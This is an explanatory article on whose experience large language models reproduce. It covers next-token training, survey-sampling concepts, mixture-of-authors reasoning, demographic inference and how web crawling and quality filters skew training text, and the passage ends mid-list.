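# Whose experience a language model continues: how far its training text represents what ordinary people would say

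## What it means to continue a text and to speak for a typical person

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Given some words, a model computes which words are likely to come next, and it learns to do this from more writing than anyone could read. Nobody picked the people who produced that writing to represent humanity. Some of them wrote a great deal, and many other people wrote nothing that a model could learn from. This raises the question of whose experience a model expresses when it writes in the first person or describes what most people think, and how close that experience is to an ordinary person's.

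A language model given the opening "On Sunday my family and I" might continue with "went to church and then to my grandmother's for lunch", "drove up to the lake house", "opened the shop at seven as usual", or "took the bus to visit my brother in prison". Each continuation fills in details that the prompt left open, such as whether Sunday is a day of rest (in Israel it begins the working week), whether the family is religious, or whether it owns a car or a second home. No ending is neutral, since even "stayed in and did nothing" presupposes a home and a day off. Any continuation therefore describes a particular kind of life, and the training text largely determines which kinds are probable.

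### How a model produces the next word

Language models process text as tokens. Most tokens are whole words and the rest are fragments, and a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for researchers. In training, the model processes trillions of tokens of existing writing. At each position, it uses only the earlier tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

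The size of each adjustment depends on a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose one opening occurs many times in the training text, and writers continue it with "went" in 70% of cases and "stayed" in 30%. If the model gives "went" a probability of *q* and "stayed" the rest, its average penalty is −(0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)). This is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.76 when *q* is 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 when *q* is 0.7. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, but only roughly, because most openings a model is given in use never occurred word for word in training.

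Those frequencies count passages, not people, so someone who described a hundred Sundays online counts a hundred times, and someone who described none isn't counted. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) compares language models with weather models. A weather model is built from measurements of the atmosphere, while a language model is built from data that is already a representation, so it models its text and not the world.

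The program writes by drawing one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. Each token therefore affects the ones drawn after it. Once the text contains "drove up to the lake house", the rest continues the Sunday of a family that has a lake house.

A setting called temperature changes the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 the 70 to 30 split stays as it is. At 0.5 it becomes about 84 to 16, at 2 about 60 to 40, and as *T* approaches zero the program writes "went" every time. Raising the temperature does not make up for the people who are underrepresented in the text. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) explains that temperature can flatten or sharpen the model's existing probabilities but keeps the ranking of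 the tokens. If "opened the shop" ranks far below "went to church" because of who wrote the text, no temperature will reverse the order. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, which cuts out the rarest continuations. Users of some recent commercial models cannot adjust the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer offers the setting, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores it.

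Psychologists also have people continue text. In a cloze task, volunteers read an unfinished sentence and supply the next word, and the share who give a certain word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared such answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of openly published models. The match was sometimes impressive, but all the models gave much too little probability to the words people produced. How a text continues and how people continue it when asked are related, but researchers have to measure them separately.

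### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, liken it to an author with many characters, because continuing a forum thread well means simulating the goals and writing styles of the people posting in it, and continuing a story means modelling its implied author as well. A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on example conversations and then reinforce the replies that people, or other models, prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes as adept at predicting what one particular character, the Assistant, might say.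 A base model given "On Sunday my family and I" continues as somebody with a family. An instruction-tuned model may do so too, or it may offer to help with the sentence. Post-training also tends to make a model's writing less varied. Most people only use instruction-tuned models because, as Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) note in *Emulate or Estimate?*, the developers of the most capable models do not release the base versions.

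### Terms from survey research

Pollsters have worked since the 1930s on how to speak for people they have not asked, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to text. The target population is the group that a claim describes, such as all adults in Norway or all nurses in Lagos. The question "what would a typical person say?" has no answer until someone names the target population, because a typical American, a typical English speaker and a typical human being lead very different lives.

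Eurostat's *Glossary:Coverage* (2021) defines coverage as the extent to which the population that statisticians observe matches the one they intend to observe. Under-coverage leaves out members of the target population, and over-coverage includes non-members. The University of Michigan's *Coverage error* instead uses "overcoverage" for listing one person more than once. Training text has all three faults because it lacks people who never publish, contains pages written by software, and includes the most prolific posters many times.

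Selection determines which of the reachable people end up in the data. Pollsters try to control it by random sampling, which gives everybody in the population "an equal (or at least a known) chance of being included", as Keeter puts it in *Polling course overview*, a set of lessons from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center. Most of the people they contact still decline to take part. A collection of web text is closer to an opt-in survey, where respondents volunteer and nobody knows their chances of inclusion. Volunteers differ from everyone else. For example, Keeter observes that people who write to officials or join protests tend to be more educated and more affluent than the average adult. Language models involve further rounds of selection. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) points out that developers decide what data to collect, and crowd workers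 filter it and give feedback on it.

Pew Research Center distinguishes these faults from measurement error, which is the difference between a response and what it is supposed to report. In text, the nearest equivalent is the difference between what people write and what happened to them.

Pollsters can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. An interview in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *When to quote survey results* describes a sample that is 56% female, drawn from a population that is 52% female. Each woman's answer then counts for 52/56, or 0.93, and each man's for 48/44, or 1.09. Weighting requires knowing which group each respondent belongs to and what share of the population that group makes up, but web pages seldom record their author's age or income. Weighting also can't correct for a group with no members in the sample, because there are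 no answers to weight.

Having more text does not make it more representative. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccine uptake among Indian adults in 2021 with official records. The larger survey, which did not use a random sample, had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. The smaller, designed survey had 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%. Adding respondents reduces the error from chance but not the error from selection, so a very large skewed sample gives a precise but wrong estimate.

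### Four meanings of "typical"

Even if coverage and selection were perfect, "what a typical person would say" could mean the most common answer, the average answer, the answer of one person picked at random, or the whole spread of answers.

Imagine that a town asks 100 residents to rate a plan to close its main street to cars, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Seventy answer 5 and thirty answer 1, so the most common answer is 5 and the average is 3.8. The table shows how four imaginary models would do if asked to answer for the town.

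| What the model does | Most common answer | Average answer | One random resident | Whole spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | Right | Too high | Never one of the thirty | Wrong |
| Always answers 4 | Wrong | Nearly right | An answer nobody gave | Wrong |
| Answers 5 in 70% of runs and 1 in 30% | Right in 70% of runs | Right over many runs | Right | Right over many runs |
| Always answers "70 chose 5 and 30 chose 1" | Can be read off | Can be worked out | Speaks as nobody | Right |

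Scoring the models on how well they predict individuals rewards a model for leaving out the minority. If the test is to guess the answer of a resident picked at random, the model that always answers 5 is right 70% of the time, while the model that reproduces the town's disagreement is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Real models can also match the most common answer or the average without reproducing the spread of answers. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 respondents to a US survey had answered a question on vaccine safety, from facts such as age, education and party. Of the real respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% took neither side and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, which was wrong for 30% of them. Gemini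 3 Flash came within 0.05 points of the true average on the five-point scale but predicted a neutral answer for only 1% of respondents, an error that checking the average alone would have missed.

The answers to some questions cannot be averaged. *Family Feud*, an American television quiz, has contestants guess the most popular replies to questions put to 100 people, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses such questions to test models. When asked one of these questions, 49 people said "magazines", 43 "newspapers", 4 "road signs" and 2 "billboards". No reply lies halfway between "magazines" and "newspapers", and most people did not give even the most common reply.

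Longer continuations make this worse because they specify more details of a person's life. Suppose a story about a family's Sunday includes five independent details, and the majority version of each is true of 70% of families. A story that uses the majority version of all five describes 0.7⁵ of families, or about 17%. In reality such details are correlated, so the true figure would differ, but usually few people are typical in every respect.

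Describing how a population's answers are distributed and answering as one of its members are also separate abilities. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the first estimation, where the model reports the distribution directly, and the second emulation, where it answers as one participant at a time and the distribution emerges from many answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can have the first ability without the second. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the term distributional pluralism for a model whose answers match the spread in a target population. It distinguished this from Overton pluralism, in which the model lays out every reasonable answer and need not indicate how many people hold each.

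Which meaning matters depends on the task. Someone who asks for a draft of a wedding speech needs it to describe their own family, so they have to correct every default detail. Advice on caring for a sick parent goes wrong if it assumes the reader has a car, paid leave and a sister nearby, however common those are. A company that replaces survey respondents with a model needs the full range of answers people would give. A nursing teacher who asks for twenty patient cases to discuss in class also needs a range, because twenty versions of the most common patient would each look fine alone but wouldn't show the students any other kind of patient.

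## Predicting a particular writer and predicting an average person

People who worry about whose experience a model expresses often argue that the training text is skewed, so the continuation must be skewed too. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some kinds of people wrote a much larger share of the training text than their share of the population.
2. Those people would say different things from everyone else.
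3. Training moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.
4. Therefore the model says what the heavy writers would say more often than the public would.

Whether the people who wrote most of the training text would answer differently from everyone else depends on the question. If they are as likely as anyone to own a toothbrush, a model will get toothbrush ownership right even though they are overrepresented. Training does roughly teach a model how often words appear in its text, but those frequencies depend on the preceding words, which usually hold clues about the writer. Farmers may have written only a small share of the internet, but they wrote most of the forum posts that open with a complaint about the lambing season, so a good prediction of the next sentence in such a post is a prediction of what a farmer would say.

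### A formula for a mixture of authors

The rules of probability make this precise:

*p*(words | context) = Σ *p*(author | context) × *p*(words | author, context)

The bar means "given", and Σ means summing over every kind of author. The left side is the probability that certain words come next. On the right, *p*(author | context) is the probability that this kind of author wrote the text so far, and *p*(words | author, context) is the probability that such an author would write those words next. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a formula of this form to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their hidden variable was a "concept", such as the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human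 Simulation*, apply it to people, with the author's emotions, beliefs and goals as the hidden variable.

Bayes' rule gives each kind of author a weight proportional to the share of the training text that such authors wrote (the prior) multiplied by how likely they were to write this particular context. The skew in the training text affects the weights through the prior.

Suppose group A is 20% of the population and writes 80% of the tokens, while group B is everyone else, and that 70% of A and 30% of B would say yes to a certain question. Across the whole population, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% would say yes. A model whose prompt gives no clue about the writer outputs yes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, even though only a minority of people would.

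If the prompt also contains a phrase that members of B are four times as likely to use, the weight on A becomes 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4), or 50%, and the model outputs "yes" half the time. The fair comparison also changes, because the people who use that phrase are not a cross-section of the public. The table shows how both change as more such phrases are added, assuming each is independent evidence.

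| Clues in the prompt | Model's weight on A | Model says yes | People who would write those clues say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 62% | 38% |
| One phrase | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| Two phrases | 20% | 38% | 31% |
| Three phrases | 6% | 32% | 30% |

The gap between the last two columns shrinks from 24 points to 2. Each clue multiplies the true odds and the model's odds by the same amount, so the model's odds on group A are always 16 times too high, but this hardly matters once the evidence for B is overwhelming. Skew therefore causes the largest errors when the prompt contains little information about the writer, as with a bare question or a request for a story about "a family". The row with two phrases could mislead anyone checking the model, because its 38% exactly matches the figure for the general public, while the people who write like that would say yes 31% of the time.

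Xie and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified kind of text. As a prompt gains examples, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the weight on the right one, provided the concepts differ enough to tell apart. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of such work, describes another result that limits the error to at most log(*N*)/τ. Here *N* is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context, so doubling the context halves the limit.

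Clues about the writer cannot correct the other term in the formula, what members of B would say, because a model learns this only from the members who write. If 45% of those who write would say yes, against 30% of B as a whole, then even a prompt that identifies the writer with certainty as a member of B leads the model to give yes a probability of 45%. Kang and colleagues state that their formula yields human frequencies only if the training text is representative, and they leave open which groups it over-represents. They also compared base models' continuations with what people actually wrote next in Reddit threads and in two collections of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means the two are indistinguishable, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. This is good evidence that base models match the people who write online, but it can't show that they match anyone else.

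Real models also depart from the formula. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to change their mind in a known direction, because they should already have changed it. When the order of the data carries no information, the average of the forecaster's future predictions must therefore equal the present one. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models do not meet this requirement, so the figures in the table describe an ideal predictor and only approximate a real one.

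### How well models can tell who is writing

Training rewards a model for inferring who is writing. In the example, a model that ignored the author would have an average penalty of 0.66 on the answer, while one that correctly identified the author's group would have a penalty of 0.61. The difference is small for one word, but it adds up over trillions of tokens.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a language model infers what type of writer produced a text and uses that to predict the next words. He trained a small model on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia. One third of the encyclopedia's writers believed a set of statements A, another third believed a different set B, and the rest believed both sets. Each article had one writer and listed ten statements, with no label for the writer's type. The trained model wrote new articles in roughly the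 right proportions: 31% were consistent with an A writer, 33% with a B writer, and 36% only with a writer who believed both sets. Andreas could identify the type of writer from the model's internal numbers at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Setting those numbers to their average for A articles made the model produce A statements 89% of the time, so the model was using its inference about the writer to choose its next words.

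Real writers are harder to classify. In 2024, *Language Models Model Us* gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012 and asked it about each author. The baseline is the accuracy of guessing based only on how common each answer is.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 correct | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| College education | 79% | 56% |
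| Age (up to 30, or over) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

The model also identified gender correctly for 80% of a set of student essays on fixed topics, which are less revealing than dating profiles. The figure for sexual orientation reflects the opposite error from the one in the worked example. Nearly everyone in the sample was straight, and the model gave too little weight to that fact and too much to weak hints in the text.

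Tests on newer models give similar results for some traits. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed everything users had openly disclosed about themselves from real chatbot conversations, then used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly published model, to infer users' traits from the rest. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common category. For the median user, the first 5% of messages were enough to settle country and gender, while age took the first 70%.

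A single message usually reveals much less. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) asked models to infer an author's traits from the text of a social media post. Claude named the author's race correctly 79% of the time, exactly what it would have scored by always answering "White". It did somewhat better on gender than it would have by always giving the most common answer, but no better or worse on most other traits. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused to answer most of the time. Names reveal more than posts do, at least about gender. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models given only the names on 263 X profiles got gender right for 94% of them and the age band for 35%. They got every trait right for only 23%.

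These inferences rest on how members of a group usually write, so they fail for people who write differently. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models texts whose style contradicted the stereotype for the author's age, and the models misjudged who had written them. A teenager who writes formally would presumably get continuations suited to someone older.

All of these tests asked the model to name a trait, which is not quite the same as using the trait when continuing a text. Still, they suggest that a model can infer a good deal from a few hundred words about where a writer lives and whether they are a man or a woman. Many real prompts are a single sentence, and for those the model's guesses about the writer depend mostly on its prior.

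### Predictors, performers and varieties of language

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that models learn to predict people, which is harder than being one of them. To predict a spelling mistake, for example, a model has to work out which mistake this particular writer will make, whereas the writer makes it without trying. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character's errors without sharing them, and considers "figuring out exactly who's talking" harder than producing the next word once the speaker is known. Commenters on the essay accepted that the training task is prediction but objected that this doesn't settle what the trained model is.

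Ordinary people's ignorance does not appear in a model's writing at its true rate, as it would if the model imitated people perfectly. Kang and colleagues report that models struggle to "unknow" things that the person they are simulating would not know. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. The typical person in a model's output is therefore probably better informed than the typical real person.

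Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, also compare the model to a performer, but one who improvises instead of settling on a part in advance. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object and later reveal it. If the chatbot generates the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. Similarly, after a model has written "On Sunday my family and I", many families are still possible, and each new word rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no authentic voice of its own under the characters. Andreas makes the same point about beliefs. A model trained on people who contradict one another has no reason to hold a view as a whole, but it can infer what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient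 would believe.

On this account, a continuation comes from one possible writer, not from an average of them all. In the worked example, suppose the model has answered yes to the first question without any clues. That answer raises the weight on group A from 80% to 90%, and the chance of yes to another question that divides the groups in the same way rises from 62% to 66%. A model of one blended person would have stayed at 62%. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) nevertheless object in *Large Human Language Models* that standard training treats text by many people as though "a single universal author" had written it. Their objection is about separate documents by the same person, which the model receives as unrelated texts. It never learns, for example, that one person wrote both an angry review and a tender birthday message. They propose training the model with a representation of each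 writer, built from that person's earlier writing, because people are more than the groups they belong to.

Sociolinguists, who study how language varies across society, have a different answer to what a language model models. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that it models a variety of language, meaning a population of texts that share certain circumstances. They distinguish three sources of variation. Dialect depends on who is writing, including their region, class and ethnicity. Register depends on the occasion, such as a sermon, a product review or a phone call. Period depends on when the text was written. Any collection of text represents some variety, whether or not its compilers know which. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott gives the example of a collection of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news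 reports going back to 1987 and 20% social media posts. A model trained on it would model that blend, and changing the proportions would change what it models.

On this account, the worked example is incomplete because it sorted text only by who wrote it. If a developer collected the same number of words from every adult in a country, but took them all from job applications, the model would still be a poor guide to what those adults say over dinner. "Author" in the formula therefore has to mean a kind of person writing on a kind of occasion at a certain time. In the 1990s, *Designing Statistical Language Learners* warned that "average English may well be a chimera" and advised researchers to train on one register at a time.

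Grieve and colleagues recommend defining the target variety first and then balancing the training text across its dialects and registers. A model trained only on American English, for instance, will tend to misread British uses of "boot" and "underground". Balancing would correct the model's prior and give it more evidence about groups that would otherwise be rare in its text. But as Trott points out, developers would first have to answer "representative of what?"

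### Whether bias follows from the design

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias would remain a problem for any model built in the current way. He starts from a neutral definition, in which a system is more biased the less its output depends on its input and the more it depends on prior leanings. Bias in this sense can be useful, and it becomes harmful when the system draws on information that people consider it wrong to use. He then gives three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States:

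- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Most nurses dress in blue on the job.
- Most nurses would choose a dress for a formal event.

The statement about healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. The ones about blue clothing and dresses merely happen to be true. Nobody minds if a system uses the one about blue clothing, but it would be offensive to guess at a party that a woman in a dress is likelier to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that training treats all three statements alike, because it rewards a model only for matching the frequencies of words. A good predictor will learn whatever produced the text, including its writers' prejudices.

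Resnik doubts that post-training can fix this. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards replies that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities, because it can otherwise drift into gibberish. Developers are therefore trying to reduce the prejudices while preserving the structure that contains them, which Resnik compares to squeezing a balloon that then bulges somewhere else. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained this way described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against text in African American dialect.

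The best reply to Resnik disputes his claim that word frequencies give a model no way to tell the three statements apart. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, responded that this was "not so clear to me". Text contains far more than the number of times "nurse" appears near "she". Writers mention male nurses without seeing a contradiction, and they complain when somebody mistakes a female surgeon for a nurse. A model has to predict those passages too, and it will do so better if it learns the difference between a definition, a habit and an insult. The invented encyclopedia offers modest support, since a model learned a distinction there that no label had marked. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn such distinctions. He answers that a model's ability to explain the difference when asked would not show that it applies the difference elsewhere, and the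 dialect results support him on that point. His argument gives good reason to expect prejudice in a model by default, but it does not show that prejudice is inevitable.

Readers of *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 discussion on the linguistics blog Language Log, raised another objection. If most nurses are women, they asked, what is wrong with thinking that a woman at a medical party is probably a nurse? Resnik replied with the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant belongs to a group that defaults more often. Even if the statistic is correct, the bank has ignored everything else it knows about the applicant. A commenter pointed out that a model often has no other information. A request for a picture of "a nurse" describes no particular person, but the system must still draw a man or a woman.

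Training on more representative text would not remove the bias that worries Resnik, because ordinary people hold prejudices too. Grieve and colleagues accept that a model trained on a socially balanced collection of English could still produce racist text, since some English text is racist. They suggest that developers could give extra weight to groups that society has disadvantaged or whose outlook it wants to encourage. This would deliberately move the model away from what a typical person would say.

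## Who writes the training text and whose writing is kept

The formula for a mixture of authors depends on how much text each kind of person wrote and on which members of each group wrote anything. Several steps between the world's population and the training text affect both. Some people are offline. Most people who are online publish little, crawlers miss many pages, filters discard most of what the crawlers collect, and developers then use some sources several times. The effects of these steps multiply. If someone writes a tenth as much as their neighbour, on pages that a filter keeps half as often, their share of the training text is a twentieth of their neighbour's.

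### People who publish little or nothing

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 2.2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, were offline in 2025. In high-income countries 94% of people used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The figure was 85% in cities and 58% in rural areas. A model can still learn about people who are offline from what others write, but its training text contains almost nothing in their own words.

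People who go online only to watch videos, read the news and message their relatives leave no public text, and a small minority of those who do publish write most of it. In 2021, Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets from the whole group. An average member of that quarter wrote about 97 times as much as an average member of the rest. Similarly, Matei and Britt (2017), in *Structural Differentiation in Social Media*, attributed 77% of Wikipedia's content to the most active 1% of its editors.

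These prolific writers are unrepresentative of the public. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that men have always outnumbered women among Wikipedia's editors and that few editors come from rural areas. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

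Professional writing has a narrow set of authors for other reasons, because journalists need an employer and novelists need a publisher. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. The most common authors in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that several developers trained models on, are American and British writers of romance, mysteries and children's books, such as Danielle Steel.

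### Languages and pages that crawlers miss

Many developers start from Common Crawl, an archive that a non-profit organisation has built since 2008 by downloading public web pages about once a month. English is the main language of a little over 40% of the pages in its recent crawls. W3Techs, which surveys website technology, finds English on about half of all sites. Less than a fifth of the world's population, around 1.5 billion people, speaks English as a first or second language. Hindi has about 600 million speakers but accounts for roughly 0.2% of Common Crawl's pages.

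Developers have often widened this gap. English accounted for 93% of the words in the training text of GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT. But language is only a rough guide to who is writing, because many people who speak another language at home publish in English. A Hindi speaker in Delhi may run a business site in English, so Indian authors are not necessarily as scarce as Hindi pages. Still, most of what a model learns from these authors is in the register they use for customers and strangers.

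Crawlers also miss pages that require a login. Anthropic's crawler, for example, does not open them, according to a company document quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. This excludes private messages, closed Facebook groups and most workplace conversation, which make up nearly everything many people write. Among public pages, Common Crawl gives priority to sites that many other sites link to, so an obscure personal page is less likely to be included than a well-known one.

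Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and many have done so since chatbots became popular. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a collection Google derived from Common Crawl. Within about a year, owners had fully closed off about 5% of C4's text to AI crawlers, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. News organisations were prominent among those who refused. Blocking therefore keeps out some of the professional writing that the other stages favour, although developers can license part of it.

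### What the quality filters keep

Much of the web consists of privacy policies, product codes, spam and repeated menus. Developers remove this material with quality filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that decide which pages enter the training text. Early developers based their standard of quality on websites they trusted.

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit users therefore selected the pages, though they had not necessarily written them. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI never released the collection, so Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica called OpenWebText. They found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The most common sources included the BBC, the *New York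 Times*, ESPN and TechCrunch, as well as blogging platforms such as Tumblr.

For GPT-3, OpenAI automated this judgement by training a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and Reddit-linked pages from random Common Crawl pages, using the words they contained. The classifier gave each page a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled the trusted sources. OpenAI then kept the page with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes.

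In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing such filters discard. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million English-language sites with an "about" page. From these pages they extracted who ran each site, what those people did and where they were. They then ran one random page from each site through ten filters that developers had used.

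Organisations ran 7.7 million of the sites and individuals only 2.6 million. Three quarters of the sites therefore present an organisation, not one person with a life to describe. The individuals were an unusual group as well. Lucy and colleagues sorted the roles that people gave themselves into the US government's occupational families, counting a person in several families if they named several jobs. The largest were:

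- arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, on 1.1 million sites
- production, which includes makers, builders and mechanics, on 620,000
- community and social service, such as therapists and pastors, on 452,000
- computing and mathematics, on 365,000
- teaching and library work, on 308,000

People with something to sell or show have a reason to put up a website, which may explain why 188,000 sites belonged to self-described photographers. Cashiers, drivers and care workers far outnumber photographers in most countries, but few of them need a site to find work.

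Software could assign a country to 6.5 million of the sites. The United States had 3.0 million of them, the United Kingdom 803,000, India 335,000, Canada 306,000 and Australia 269,000. New Zealand had 78,000 and Nigeria 30,000, although Nigeria has more than forty times as many people as New Zealand and English is its official language.

Six of the ten filters judged quality and four judged whether a page was in English. Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict developer, who keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages, and a lenient one, who removes only the bottom tenth. If a person's role made no difference, each figure in the table below would be close to 10%.

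| Pages that the filter was trained to recognise | Roles kept most by the strict developer | Roles removed most by the lenient developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
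| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The filters mostly sorted pages by subject. A filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept pages about software, while one trained on Wikipedia kept pages about music and film. Among the factors measured, a site's topic generally affected its quality score more than its location or whether an individual ran it. The Wikipedia filter gave low scores to pages by people who described themselves by ordinary domestic roles. For example, it put about a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma" in the bottom tenth.

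Most of the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations', even among sites on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The strict developer with the GPT-3 filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. Hand-written rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, which check things like length and repetition, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Organisations' pages tend to be short and repetitive, and many of them list products. Filtering therefore makes the text somewhat more personal than the raw web, though organisations remain the majority.

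Occupational prestige was only weakly related to quality scores. For five of the six quality filters, pages by people in more prestigious jobs scored higher, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that prestige accounts for 3% to 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Salary correlated significantly with scores from only two filters, at 0.21 for both. The prestige ratings came from American surveys, so they may not fit sites from other countries.

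Lucy and colleagues also found no reliable link between a country's total economic output and how well its pages scored. Three filters showed weak correlations, but these disappeared when the researchers excluded China, which has an enormous economy and often had the lowest scores. This is limited evidence that the filters treat rich and poor countries equally, because the researchers used total output, by which India ranks far above Switzerland, instead of income per person. Equal treatment by a filter also doesn't help a country whose people have few sites to begin with.

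The English-language filters had clearer geographical effects. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained paragraphs in another language, often a translation of the English text. An author in Taipei who writes in English for foreign readers can therefore have a page removed because it includes a Chinese version. Other removed pages were entirely in English, but the software misread the names of local people, places and products. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four language filters after the researchers allowed for differences in topic.

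Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, while developers use several in sequence. The study's method could not include people without their own website. The researchers also deliberately left out race and gender, which few people state on an "about" page.

### Filters and the places people come from

A jeweller's shop page and a journalist's article differ in both the writer and the kind of writing, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the GPT-3 filter on newspapers written by American high-school students. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. For 968 of the schools, they had enough data to estimate how the average score varied with characteristics of the school and its surroundings.

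Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. A school's average score rose by one percentage point with each of the following, when the others stayed the same:

- an urban share of the county's population that was 14 points higher
- a share of college graduates among local adults that was 17 points higher
- local home values that were twice as high
- four times as many students

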